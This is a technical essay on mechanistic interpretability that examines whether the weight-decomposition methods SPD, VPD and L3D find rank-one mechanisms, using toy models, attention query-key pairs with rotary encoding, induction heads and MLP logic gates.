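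The high reconstruction losses are a good reason to reject the split in this model, but that decision depends on how much the stray outputs matter, and weighting the losses differently could reverse it. Two of VPD's changes to the training losses have opposite effects on this decision. The penalty on frequent use, as Bushnaq and colleagues define it, multiplies the penalty for each use by the logarithm of how often a subcomponent is in use across the batch. Their language-model batches contained 32,768 text positions, so the factor is about 15 for a subcomponent that is always on and about 8.4 for one that is on at one position in a hundred. This makes a split by feature more attractive. The adversarial masks make it less attractive, because they can remove the most damaging combination of stray outputs. SPD's result on W_out therefore can't be used to predict what VPD would return.

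### Whether the stray outputs are errors

Braun and colleagues designed the model as an example of computation in superposition, in which a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025) dispute that the model does this in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. A network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the other 50 would have a mean squared error of 0.0833 per feature. The trained network's error is lower, at about 0.06, which looked like evidence that it computes all 100.

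Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to the random embedding. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only roughly perpendicular, so embedding the features and reading them out again mixes them slightly. The residual connection passes this mixture to the output, and the neurons have to make up for it. In effect, the neurons are learning the target

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where M is a matrix that describes the mixing. With M set to zero, the trained network was no better than one that ignores half the features. With a random M, the advantage came back, and for small M it grew almost in proportion to M's size. The mixing might merely have helped training to find a good solution. To test this, they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without, and the loss rose immediately to the level of the simple baseline or above.

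This finding also bears on the rank of W_out. Bhagat and colleagues found that the entries of the product W_outW_in correlate strongly with the entries of M, and that the neurons read and write mostly within the 50-dimensional space in which M has positive eigenvalues. So one feature's effect on the other 99 outputs is, at least in part, a learned correction. A split that discards this effect loses some of the computation, which favours SPD's answer over APD's.

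It also makes that answer less interesting, because the rank-50 component may largely be an approximation of a linear mixing matrix that got into the task by accident. This is an inference from the correlations, and Bhagat and colleagues stress that they have not fully reverse-engineered the network.

A follow-up, *Compressed computation under L4 loss is likely computation in superposition* (2026), describes a version without the accident. It has no residual connection and is trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The fourth power penalizes large errors much more heavily, so the network can no longer achieve a low loss by ignoring half of the features. It then learns all 100 functions about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across features, divided by its mean, is 0.031, compared with 0.999 under the squared error. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers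 tried had the same effect, and adding the random embedding back made no real difference.

The researchers also worked out much of how this network operates. Each feature has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that it switches on. Its weights average about 0.34 to these neurons and about −0.02 to the others. When the feature is positive, the ReLU sets the small negative inputs to zero. W_out then recovers each feature from its codeword neurons. When the researchers moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's codeword neurons, the network's strongest output was always the second feature.

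In this network, W_out probably does not act as a single block. When one feature is present and positive, about 44 of the 50 neurons are at zero, so if W_out were split by neuron into 50 rank-one pieces, a single feature would need only five to seven of them. Splitting W_out by rows is a serious alternative, with one piece for the wanted output and 99 for the interference. It isn't clear whether SPD would return either split, or which one. The follow-up proposes testing APD and SPD on this network next, which would show whether the rank-50 component arises from this kind of task or only from the flawed version of it.

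### Seven weekdays on a circle

A rank-two map could also turn up outside toy models, wherever a network represents something in two dimensions. Anything cyclical is a natural candidate. The following example uses made-up numbers, and nobody has run it as an experiment.

In this example, the days of the week lie on a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0) and each following day about 51.4 degrees further round. A weight matrix R maps each day to the next. R is therefore a rotation by about 51.4 degrees, with rows (0.623, −0.782) and (0.782, 0.623), and its rank is two. We assume that the seven days are equally common, the points have no noise, nothing else uses these two dimensions, and later layers need both output coordinates exactly. We also assume that a piece has importance 0 if it contributes nothing and 1 otherwise.

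No two of the seven points lie on the same line through the centre, so a read direction can be perpendicular to at most one day, and each piece is active on at least six days. R needs at least two pieces, which makes at least 12 uses over the week, compared with 14 if both pieces are active every day. A third piece would bring the total to at least 18. The total is 12 only when the two pieces are inactive on different days. There are 21 ways to choose those two days, and all of them give the same minimality loss.

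In one of these solutions, the first piece reads along (0, 1), which is perpendicular to Monday, and the second reads along (−0.782, 0.623), which is perpendicular to Tuesday, so each piece is idle on one of those days. On Friday the two pieces contribute (0.124, −0.541) and (−0.346, −0.434), which add up to (−0.222, −0.975), the position of Saturday. Neither contribution is itself the position of a weekday. A researcher who looked up when each piece is important would find "every day except Monday" and "every day except Tuesday", and would have little reason to guess that the matrix maps each day to the next.

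The best choice of pieces depends on how often each day appears in the data. If Saturday and Sunday each make up 30 percent of the examples and the other days 8 percent each, the best pair has one piece that is idle on Saturday and another that is idle on Sunday. This pair averages 1.4 uses per example, while the pair for Monday and Tuesday averages 1.84. The method would therefore return a basis determined by the frequency of the days, although the rotation is unchanged and treats all the days alike.

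The difficulty remains even if we relax the assumptions. A loss that allows partial importances could break some of the ties, since the two pieces are larger for some pairs of days than for others. But rotating a solution by one day gives another solution with the same sum, which is equally good if the loss measures errors equally in all directions. This rotation changes every pair of directions, so at least seven solutions always tie. With noise in the points, no day is exactly perpendicular to anything, and much of the small advantage disappears. For a quantity that takes every position on the circle, such as the time of day, every split is equally good.

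The example also exposes a weakness in the working test of elementarity. Taken literally, the test counts R as two mechanisms, because on Monday one piece is idle and the output depends on the other. But 21 incompatible ways of splitting R all pass the test, so passing it does not show that R consists of two mechanisms. A better test would require the data to clearly favour one split over the rest. Under that test, R counts as a single elementary computation of rank two.

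There is some evidence that language models contain multi-dimensional features. The best-known examples from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) are circles formed by the days of the week and the months of the year. Braun and colleagues cite this paper, and one of their requirements for a decomposition is that it allow for multi-dimensional mechanisms.

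However, a circle in a model's activations does not show that the weights use it as a unit. Deciding whether a day falls on a weekend is a rank-one use of the two-dimensional feature, because it takes only one read direction. In the made-up example, a direction halfway between Saturday and Sunday gives 0.90 for both of them and at most 0.22 for any other day, so a threshold can separate the weekend from the weekdays. Moving to the next day takes both ranks. Since the same circle can be used in either way, evidence about the size claim has to come from the matrices that read it.

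### Circuits of rank five in Local Loss Landscape Decomposition

One way to get evidence about rank is to decompose the weights into pieces that may have different ranks and compare the results. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) present such a method in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) looks for directions in parameter space, which they call subnetworks, and the researcher sets the rank that each subnetwork may have in each weight matrix.

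L3D works with gradients instead of ablations. For each input, it picks another input at random and measures the distance between the network's two outputs. It then computes the gradient of this distance, which describes how a small change to each weight would move the first output towards or away from the second. L3D trains a set of subnetworks so that a few of them at a time can reconstruct these gradients. In the toy experiments, it keeps the top 10 percent of the subnetworks' contributions in each batch. The subnetworks don't have to add up to the network's weights.

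The method did well on networks with rank-one circuits. Chrisman and colleagues trained a small network to output fixed combinations of ten input features through a five-dimensional middle layer. Ten rank-one subnetworks each matched one input feature. The coefficients derived from these subnetworks agreed closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92), and 6.4 percent of the gradient remained unexplained.

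The higher-rank experiment used 30 input features in six groups of five. The features in a group are always present or absent together, although their strengths vary independently. By the working test, the computation for each group is elementary and has rank five, because any input that requires the piece for one feature also requires the pieces for the other four. If the five features were present or absent independently, the same matrices could count as containing five rank-one mechanisms.

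Chrisman and colleagues gave L3D eight subnetworks. With a maximum rank of three, it found one subnetwork for each group and left two unused. Other ranks gave similar subnetworks. Surprisingly, rank-one subnetworks reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as rank-five ones.

The gradients may account for much of this apparent support for rank-one pieces. For a single input to a network of this kind, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of the incoming activations and the error signal from the output, so it has rank one whatever the rank of the circuit. The inputs within a group are also very alike. The five strengths lie between 0 and 1, so they are all positive, and the average pattern accounts for about 75 percent of their total squared length, most of which one read direction can therefore capture.

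A rank-one matrix cannot capture the differences between the five features. It has the same write direction whichever feature in the group is strong, while the network combines the five in different ways for its outputs. L3D's result is therefore good evidence that a rank-one subnetwork can locate a circuit of rank five, but poor evidence that it can replace that circuit.

A nonlinear toy network trained to square each of five inputs gave similar results. Chrisman and colleagues restricted the subnetworks to rank one and varied their number from 3 to 15. Each subnetwork still corresponded to a single input, and the error fell as they added subnetworks. They had no firm expectation about the rank of the underlying circuits.

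Chrisman and colleagues also applied L3D to one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories. They used 100 subnetworks and set the ranks to about a tenth of the original dimensions, a choice they call "relatively arbitrary". Many subnetworks were easy to interpret, such as one involved in predicting "you" after "Thank", but 40 percent of the gradient remained unexplained. Inferring the size of a language model's circuits from these subnetworks would first require a comparison of ranks like the one in the toy model.

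## Attention patterns as pairs of rank-one subcomponents

Rank is harder to judge in attention because the query and key matrices jointly produce each attention score. A rank-one subcomponent of one matrix affects the score only through subcomponents of the other, so its effect depends on them.

### From queries and keys to a sum over pairs

At position i in a text, an attention head multiplies the activation vector xᵢ by a query matrix W_Q to get a query. At every position j up to i, it multiplies xⱼ by a key matrix W_K to get a key. The dot product of query and key is the attention score, which most models divide by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores for position i into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The value and output matrices determine what the head moves from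 each position, and the weight scales how much it moves.

Written out in full, the score is

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_QᵀW_K) xⱼ

The QK form is the product W_QᵀW_K. *SVD-Attention* (2026) points out that attention scores depend on the input only through this product, whose rank is at most the number of dimensions in the head. In the language model that VPD decomposed, activation vectors have 768 entries but each head has 128 dimensions.

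Bushnaq and colleagues replace both matrices with their rank-one pieces. If query piece c has read direction v_Qc and write direction u_Qc, and key piece c′ has v_Kc′ and u_Kc′, multiplying out gives

W_QᵀW_K = Σ_c Σ_c′ v_Qc (u_Qcᵀu_Kc′) v_Kc′ᵀ

The bracket in the middle is a dot product, so each term of the sum is a number times the outer product of two vectors. Each term is therefore a rank-one matrix, although it combines one piece from each of two weight matrices. Both vectors are read directions, one for the later position and one for the earlier.

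For example, suppose a query piece reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 1), and a key piece reads (0, 1) and writes (1, 1). The middle number is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. If the later position holds (2, 5) and the earlier one holds (4, 1), the pair adds 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 to the score. If either position has a zero in the coordinate its piece reads, the pair adds nothing, so the pair works much like a rule with two conditions, one for each position.

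In layer 1 of the VPD model, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces are live, meaning that their average causal importance is above one in a million. They form 720 pairs in each head, but the sum of these pairs has rank at most 15, because all the pairs that share a query piece also share a read direction and so add up to one rank-one matrix.

### Whether the unit is the piece or the pair

One argument for treating the pair as the unit is that a write direction means little by itself inside a head. Multiplying all the query write directions by an invertible matrix M and all the key write directions by the inverse of Mᵀ changes the individual directions but leaves every middle number, and therefore every score, the same. Position encodings, discussed below, restrict M but don't remove this freedom altogether.

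The ablation tests support treating the subcomponent, rather than the pair, as the elementary mechanism. If a query subcomponent has mask m and a key subcomponent has mask m′, their pair contributes mm′ times its usual amount. Removing the pair requires setting one of the masks to zero, which also removes every other pair that contains that subcomponent. So if both subcomponents have other partners, no choice of masks removes only the one pair. Pairs also don't fit the definition of a component as a sum of subcomponents in parameter space, because a pair is a product. If one query subcomponent is in two pairs, a clustering step has to assign it to one of them.

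*SVD-Attention* applies singular value decomposition directly to the QK form, splitting it into pairs of query and key directions. This gives at most as many pairs as the head has dimensions, and each query direction is matched with exactly one key direction, so pairs don't share pieces. But, as in a single matrix, singular value decomposition cannot separate mechanisms in superposition.

If a behaviour needs only one pair of subcomponents, the claim that mechanisms are rank-one holds whether we treat the pair or each half as the unit. The pair is rank-one in the QK form, and each half is rank-one in its own weight matrix. The claim is in doubt only if a behaviour needs several pairs that the head cannot use separately.

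### How one pair holds a positional profile

Many language models can attend to the previous token using a single pair of subcomponents because they use rotary position encoding (RoPE), even though the table of scores has high rank. In a text of 512 positions, the table with a 1 for each previous token and a 0 everywhere else has rank 511.

With RoPE, a head rotates each query and key before taking their dot product. It divides its 128 dimensions into 64 planes and turns the vector in each plane by an angle proportional to its position in the text, with a different speed for each plane. If the query and the key are τ positions apart, the common part of their rotations cancels, and the middle number of a pair becomes

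u_Qcᵀ R_τ u_Kc′ = Σₗ Aₗ cos(θₗτ + φₗ)

R_τ is the rotation for distance τ, and θₗ is the rotation speed of plane l. The write directions determine the amplitudes Aₗ and the phases φₗ. R_τ has full rank, but between two vectors it gives only one number for each distance, so the pair stays rank-one at every distance. Its strength varies with distance along a curve that can be complicated.

Three planes are enough for a crude previous-token head. Suppose the speeds are 2, 1 and 0.5 radians per position, all amplitudes are 1, and the phases make the three cosines peak together at distance 1. The score is then 3 for the previous token, about 1.0 at distances 0 and 2, −0.5 at distance 3 and 0.04 at distance 4. Softmax over these five positions gives the previous token 74 percent of the attention.

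Large models seem to contain heads that work this way. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that put at least 10 percent of their attention, on average, on one fixed distance of less than five tokens. For each such head, the researchers stacked the queries into one matrix and the keys into another, both taken before rotation. In each model, the largest singular value accounted for more than 90 percent of the total squared singular values in at least one of the two matrices, averaged over these heads. Tokens with different meanings thus had nearly the same query or nearly the same key, and the scores varied mainly with distance. The pattern also persisted when they fed the models random tokens.

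The query and key weights of these heads had much higher rank than the queries and keys they produced. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, this was because token vectors lie roughly on a cone, so they all have a large component along one axis, which the weights pick out. In Qwen, large constants added to the queries and keys had the same effect. The rank of a weight matrix can therefore be much higher than the rank of what a head does with it. But these are measurements of activations, so they don't show whether the rest of each matrix could be removed.

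### Three attention behaviours in a decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues did test removal in layer 1 of their four-layer model (the second layer, counting from zero). Besides the 15 query and 48 key pieces, this layer has 226 live pieces in the value matrix and 97 in the output matrix. They decomposed each matrix for all six heads at once, so a query piece has one read direction and a write direction with a separate block of 128 numbers for each head. Each query-key pair therefore has six positional profiles, one for each head. None of the query and key pieces is confined to a single head, although some are heavily concentrated in one or two.

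The clearest case is attention to the previous token. Two subcomponents, q:316 and k:329, have the largest weights in their matrices and are also important most often, on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens. Because nearly every token activates both, the pair would have little effect without RoPE. It would add a similar amount to every attention score, and adding the same amount to all scores doesn't change the softmax output. With RoPE, the pair's contribution is large at short distances and weak or negative further back. This holds in several heads, including head 1, which places about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token.

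Ablating q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attend to them strongly. Ablating other query pieces made no distinguishable difference. This is good evidence that one query piece is responsible for the behaviour, but it doesn't isolate the pair's effect, because q:316 has other partners. To test the pair itself, Bushnaq and colleagues subtracted its contribution from the attention scores in example texts, and attention to recent tokens again fell sharply.

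Another partner of q:316 is k:119, which is important on 16 percent of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and newlines but also some common words such as "the" and "and". The pair generally contributes most at longer distances, so later tokens attend to earlier boundaries in the text. They attend many tokens back in head 4 but only a few in heads 0 and 5.

Both pairs appear in a single prediction when the model has to close an angle bracket. After an opening bracket and the letters u and v, separated by a comma, the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. At v, q:316 is the only query piece in layer 1 that this prediction requires. At the opening bracket, the prediction requires both k:329 and k:119. Ablating layer 1's output pieces at v reduced the probability to 0.015.

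The subcomponent q:308 is more selective. It responds to linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains", but on many of them it has no causal importance. It tends to matter when a word like "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, and usually not after "she" or "they". This is because its two main partners are k:218, which responds to "it", and k:485, which responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". If neither is active earlier in the text, q:308 has little to interact with and barely changes the attention pattern.

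A query piece that receives a strong signal can thus be important or unimportant, depending on another position in the text. VPD assigns a causal importance to each piece, but that value reflects the state of the pairs the piece belongs to. VPD's importance predictor can distinguish these cases because it takes the whole text as input, unlike SPD's original predictor.

The two partners, k:218 and k:485, have overlapping functions. In "make it probable", the pair with k:218 detects the word "it", but the pair with k:485 doesn't. When either key piece is important, the same four value pieces are the most likely to be important too, but a fifth tends to be important only when k:485 is. Neither pair is very precise. For example, the pair with k:218 often makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

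These two behaviours can be separated because k:218 and k:485 are important on different tokens. Rank alone would not separate them, since both pairs use the read direction of q:308 and their sum in any one head and at any one distance is therefore also a rank-one matrix.

Each of the three behaviours fits in a single pair, which supports the size claim for this kind of attention. However, Bushnaq and colleagues chose all three from one layer of a small model, and the evidence on q:308 is mainly interaction strengths and example texts. The behaviours also only require the head to detect a fixed class of tokens or a fixed distance, not to compare two tokens.

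### Matching a token to itself

An induction head compares tokens. If a text contains "Anna Berg" and later "Anna" again, an induction head at the second "Anna" attends to "Berg", and the model predicts "Berg". This requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer to copy each token's identity to the next position, so that the position of "Berg" also stores the identity of "Anna". The induction head must then give its highest score wherever the stored identity matches the current token, whichever token that is.

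Leaving RoPE aside, a single pair's score is a number that depends on the query position times a number that depends on the key position. Changing the query can therefore only scale all the scores together or reverse their order. A single pair cannot give the highest score to one key for "Anna", another for "Peter" and a third for "Maria".

If the tokens have orthonormal vectors e₁, e₂ and so on, the obvious solution is one pair per token. If the records use the same vectors, the QK form is the sum of the matrices eₜeₜᵀ, and the score is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. When the current token is the third, only the pair for e₃ contributes, so every other pair can be removed without changing the score. By the working test, this form contains many rank-one mechanisms, however high its total rank.

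But a head with 128 dimensions has room for only 128 perpendicular directions, and the VPD model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so tokens have to share dimensions. Suppose five tokens have the corners of the pentagon, d₁ to d₅, as their vectors. The five terms dₜdₜᵀ again add up to 2.5 times the identity, so a token's score with itself is 2.5. Keeping only the matching term, which is d₁d₁ᵀ for the first token, cuts this score to 1. Every token therefore needs all five terms, and so the whole rank-two form.

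How much this matters for the model depends on how sharp the softmax is. For the query d₁, the matching term alone gives every key 0.4 times its score under the full form, so the order of the keys doesn't change. If each of the five tokens appears once among the keys, attention to the match falls from 73 to 43 percent, which is a serious error. If the query weights are multiplied by ten, all the scores become ten times larger. The full form then gives the match practically all the attention, and the matching term alone still gives it 99.8 percent. With attention this sharp, the other four terms look removable, and a split into five rank-one pairs becomes attractive again.

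Whether that split passes a full ablation test depends on how the masks are chosen. Suppose the head has one query piece and one key piece for each token, with perpendicular write directions for different tokens. The matching pieces must stay on, and an adversary may scale all the others. If the adversary can choose the key masks separately at each position, it can hold the matching token's score at 1 and raise a neighbouring token's score to about 1.27 (before multiplying by ten), so the head attends to the wrong token no matter how large the multiplier is. If it must use the same random values at every position, the matching token's score is always higher by at least 0.38. So the same head could count as five rank-one mechanisms or one rank-two mechanism, depending on how sharp its attention is and how strict the test is.

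### What a toy induction head can show

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* applied SPD to a toy induction head on a task that avoids this problem. Each sequence has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 128, including a special marker that appears once at a random position and once at the end. The model has two layers with one head each and activation vectors with only 16 entries, and it must predict the token that followed the first marker. In the first layer, the token after the first marker must attend to that marker, and in the second layer, the final marker must attend to that token.

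Each query and key matrix had exactly one important piece out of 100 available. In the second layer, the query piece was important only at the final marker and the key piece only at the token to be copied. This is the expected circuit, and the decomposed head's attention in that layer hardly differed from the original (a KL divergence of 0.002). But since there is only one kind of marker, the second head only has to detect whether a position follows a marker, and one pair is enough for that. The result doesn't show whether one pair would be enough for a head that has to match any token with itself.

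The first layer is less clear. This model adds a position vector to each token before computing queries and keys, instead of using rotary encoding. Christensen and Riggs found that the key matrix aligns each token with the next position's vector. When they left the position vector out of the query, attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.094. The original head therefore matches positions. A single pair cannot do this in general, for the same reason it cannot match tokens.

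The decomposition may need only one pair because the importance predictor, which has its own attention across the sequence, switches the query piece on almost only at the token after the marker. Where no query piece is on, attention becomes uniform. This would also explain why attention in the first layer differed much more from the original, with a divergence of 0.385. The training loss covered only the prediction at the last position, so it did not penalize such errors elsewhere in the first layer as long as that prediction stayed right.

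The second layer's value matrix, which carries the identity of the copied token, did use more than one rank. SPD found 11 important pieces there, about five of which were active at a time. Christensen and Riggs believe this is because the final position has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. Unlike the pieces of the output matrix in the compressed-computation model, these don't all act together, but there isn't a separate piece for each token either.

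### Ranks of matching in larger models

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) measure matching most directly, in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They compare keys that match a query in one respect with keys that don't, while holding other factors fixed. They average the outer product of query and key for each group, then subtract one average from the other. They estimate how many dimensions the match uses from the rank of the difference, counted as the number of singular values needed to account for 99 percent of its squared Frobenius norm.

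In Llama 3.1-8B, they studied heads that attend to list items in a given category, such as fruits or animals. The difference had rank one for each of the five categories. This is weak evidence that each category uses one pair, because the method makes the result likely from the start. Every query in the average is for the same category, and if the queries otherwise vary independently of the keys, the difference is the outer product of two averages, which has rank one.

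The results on binding are more informative because the queries there vary in what they match. The model read texts that assign nine objects to nine boxes and then had to name the box of one object. Some heads found the right box partly by the object's place in the order and partly by its identity. Matching by order usually had rank 2 or 3, and matching by identity had rank 9 or 10. Swapping either part between two keys moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both parts moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

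A toy experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why these ranks don't settle whether such a match is one mechanism or several. They trained a single head to find the item whose two hidden variables matched those of a query. When the head had enough dimensions, each coordinate of the query's variables interacted almost only with the same coordinate of the key's. They infer that the head split the variables into independent parts. But a multiple of the identity matrix has this property in every set of perpendicular coordinates, so a map that acts as a whole would give the same result. Every input also had a value for every coordinate, so all the supposed parts were always active. When the head had too few dimensions, different coordinates interacted as well. Lee and colleagues suggest that softmax makes this compression possible by favouring the highest score.

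Among these results, matching by order is the most likely example of an elementary form with rank above one. Nine places in the order share two or three dimensions, so terms for individual places would have to overlap, much as they do in the pentagon. But this estimate of the dimensions comes from queries and keys rather than weights, and a head with sharp enough attention might still work without the terms that don't match.

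## Nonlinear lookups in MLP layers

In attention, a sharp enough softmax can make pieces removable that a linear map would need. The nonlinearity in an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) can have a similar effect, because it sometimes lets one read direction do a job that seems to require two. MLP layers alternate with attention in most language models and process each position in the text separately. A simple MLP layer computes

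y = W_out σ(W_in x + b)

W_in maps the activation vector x to a set of neurons, b sets each neuron's threshold, σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and W_out maps the neurons' values back to the space of x.

A single rank-one matrix can't be a nonlinear mechanism, since multiplying by a matrix is linear. The mechanism needs at least one piece of W_in, or the neurons won't respond to its input, and at least one piece of W_out, or nothing they compute will leave the layer. Suppose it has exactly one of each. If the piece of W_in has read direction v and write direction u, and the piece of W_out has read direction r and write direction w, the mechanism computes

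w Σᵢ rᵢ σ(uᵢ(v·x) + bᵢ)

With one rank-one piece of W_in and one of W_out, the output is a fixed vector times a function of one number, v·x. With ReLU neurons, that function is made of straight segments, with at most one bend per neuron. Given enough neurons, the two pieces can therefore approximate any continuous function of v·x over a limited range. The result can't depend on anything else in the input, so a mechanism can be rank-one in W_in only if it needs just one such number from its input.

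In the compressed-computation model, Bushnaq and colleagues found one piece of W_in per feature, even though W_out formed a rank-50 block. The result for W_in makes sense because each function in the model depends on a single feature, so functions of two inputs are a harder test of whether mechanisms are rank-one.

### Logic gates and products

Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, so that their sum s is 0, 1 or 2. AND is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and a single neuron computes it as ReLU(s − 1). XOR is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Two neurons compute it as ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1), which is 0, 1 and 0 when s is 0, 1 and 2. Both neurons take s as input, so both rows of W_in are (1, 1) and the matrix has rank one.

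The same two neurons can compute AND and XOR at once. W_out then has a row (0, 1) for AND and a row (1, −2) for XOR, so its rank is two. When both inputs are 1, the neurons output 2 and 1, and the XOR row gives 2 − 2 = 0. When only one input is 1, they output 1 and 0, and the AND row gives 0. Each row gives zero whenever the other is nonzero, so W_out contains two rank-one mechanisms that depend on the same part of W_in.

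A network could also compute XOR as ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). This agrees with the other formula on all four inputs, but its three neurons have input weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so W_in has rank two. The rank of W_in therefore depends on which solution training finds.

The product of two continuous inputs does require two read directions. Let x and y take any value from −1 to 1, and suppose the layer reads only ax + by. If a or b is zero, the layer ignores one of the inputs. Otherwise, scale a and b so that neither exceeds 1 in size. The inputs (0, 0) and (b, −a) then both give a reading of zero, although their products are 0 and −ab. Two directions are enough, because

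xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

and each square is a function of one number. With ten straight segments for each square, 20 neurons compute the product with an error of at most 0.01.

By the working test, this W_in is one elementary computation of rank two. We can split it into a piece that reads x and a piece that reads y, both of which write to all 20 neurons, but the output never depends on only one of them. If either input is zero, the output is zero however we scale the pieces, so neither matters. If both inputs are clearly nonzero, both pieces matter.

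Restricting the inputs to −1, 0 and 1 brings the required rank back down to one. The sum z = x + 3y is different for each of the nine combinations, so it identifies the input completely:

| x + 3y | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Four neurons reproduce the bottom row:

xy = 2ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(z − 1) + 2ReLU(−z − 2) − ReLU(−z − 1)

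Four neurons with two read directions also work, since xy equals (|x + y| − |x − y|)/2 on these inputs and each absolute value takes two neurons. This rank-two version tolerates noise better. If each input is off by up to 0.1, its output is off by at most 0.1, while the rank-one output can be off by 0.4 because that version multiplies errors in y by three. Extra neurons could absorb these errors by flattening the function around each of the nine values.

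On a finer grid, extra neurons no longer help because small input errors can cause large output errors. If x and y come in steps of 0.1, the sum x + 21y still separates all 441 combinations, and 40 neurons can compute the product from it. But for x = 1 and y = 0.9, overestimating y by 0.005 changes the output from 0.9 to almost −1, because the sum is then nearly the same as for x = −1 and y = 1.

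The rank of W_in depends on the function being computed, which inputs occur, how noisy they are, how many neurons are available and which solution the network learned. Activations in a language model are always noisy, since superposition alone causes interference. Rank-one lookups are therefore most plausible for combinations of a few on-or-off features, and least plausible for arithmetic on continuous quantities.

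### Pieces that write to the same neurons

Pieces of W_in add up before the nonlinearity but not after it. Suppose we split the AND neuron's read direction into a piece for x₁ and a piece for x₂. When both inputs are 1, either piece alone gives ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, but the two together give 1, so each piece has an effect only if the other is present. Both pieces are needed exactly when both inputs are 1, so minimality favours a single piece that reads x₁ + x₂.

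Ablations can be misleading when pieces interact. When both inputs of the XOR network are 1, completely removing its one input piece leaves the output at 0, which is correct. Halving the piece gives a sum of 1 and an output of 1, which is wrong. Here, only partial ablation reveals that the output depends on the piece.

OR creates a different problem. Two neurons compute it as ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which rises to 1 and stays there. If W_in has separate pieces for x₁ and x₂ and both inputs are 1, we can remove either piece but not both. The masks only have to add up to at least 1, so the causal importances can be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or a half each. With an exponent of 2, the minimality loss is lowest for the even split, at 0.5 instead of 1. With an exponent of 0.4, where VPD's training ends, the even split has a loss of about 1.5, so one piece gets all the importance and the other appears unused.

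Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model with this kind of redundancy. It has two attention layers that can each copy a number to the next position. They randomly switched off one of the two layers during training, so the model had to learn the copying twice. The final softmax works like an OR gate. Their decomposition missed many of the attention pieces, which stayed in the leftover matrix. They also found preliminary signs of missed pieces in a decomposition aimed at CSS code, though not in the one for the numpy and pandas prompts. A count of important pieces can therefore be too low wherever a nonlinearity saturates.

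### Measuring interactions in a decomposed language model

The VPD paper discusses the problem in an appendix. Bushnaq and colleagues traced circuits in their model with attributions, which estimate how strongly one subcomponent influences another but do not describe the function that connects them. For W_in and the query, key and value matrices, that function is nearly linear, because the only nonlinearity in between is a normalization step that rescales the whole activation vector. For W_out, the function can be very complicated, because each subcomponent takes input from many neurons, and each neuron may respond nonlinearly to every subcomponent of W_in.

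Their theoretical reason for optimism is that training should discourage interactions between unrelated circuits. If one MLP layer stores the city of the Eiffel Tower and also does modular addition on months, any nonlinear interaction between the two would be interference and could produce wrong answers. They expect strong interactions mainly among related subcomponents, such as those for closing brackets, and between the few subcomponents that are active almost everywhere and nearly all the others. Both cases would be manageable because small blocks of interacting subcomponents are much easier to analyse than a layer in which every subcomponent affects every other.

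Superposition limits this argument about incentives. If a network packs more circuits into a layer than the layer has neurons, some circuits must share neurons. The network can then only keep the interference small or ensure that circuits sharing neurons are rarely used at the same time.

To check, Bushnaq and colleagues computed an interaction strength for every pair of subcomponents c and c′ of W_in:

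I(c, c′) = [ Σᵢ |U_ic| |U_ic′| / Σᵢ |U_ic|² ] × [ Σ |g_c a_c| |g_c′ a_c′| / Σ |g_c a_c|² ]

U_ic is the weight from subcomponent c to neuron i, a_c is the dot product of c's read direction with the activation vector, and g_c is c's causal importance. The sums in the second bracket run over all positions in a sample of text. The first bracket measures how much the two subcomponents write to the same neurons, and the second measures how much they overlap in the positions where they are important and have large activations.

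Suppose c writes to neurons 1 and 2 with weight 1, and c′ writes to neurons 2 and 3 with weight 2. Suppose also that c is important at 100 positions and c′ at 10 of those, and that each has an activation of 1 wherever it is important. Then I(c, c′) is 2/2 × 10/100 = 0.1, and I(c′, c) is 2/8 × 10/10 = 0.25. The measure is deliberately asymmetric, because a subcomponent that dominates a neuron affects a weaker one there much more than the weaker one affects it. Every subcomponent scores 1 with itself, so a score far below 1 indicates little interaction.

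In layer 0, most scores were much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones were between subcomponents that clustering had placed in the same component, or involved a small set of subcomponents that interact with almost all the others. The other layers showed the same two patterns, but layer 1 had especially many interactions. Bushnaq and colleagues say this may be another sign that their decomposition of that layer is "somewhat pathological".

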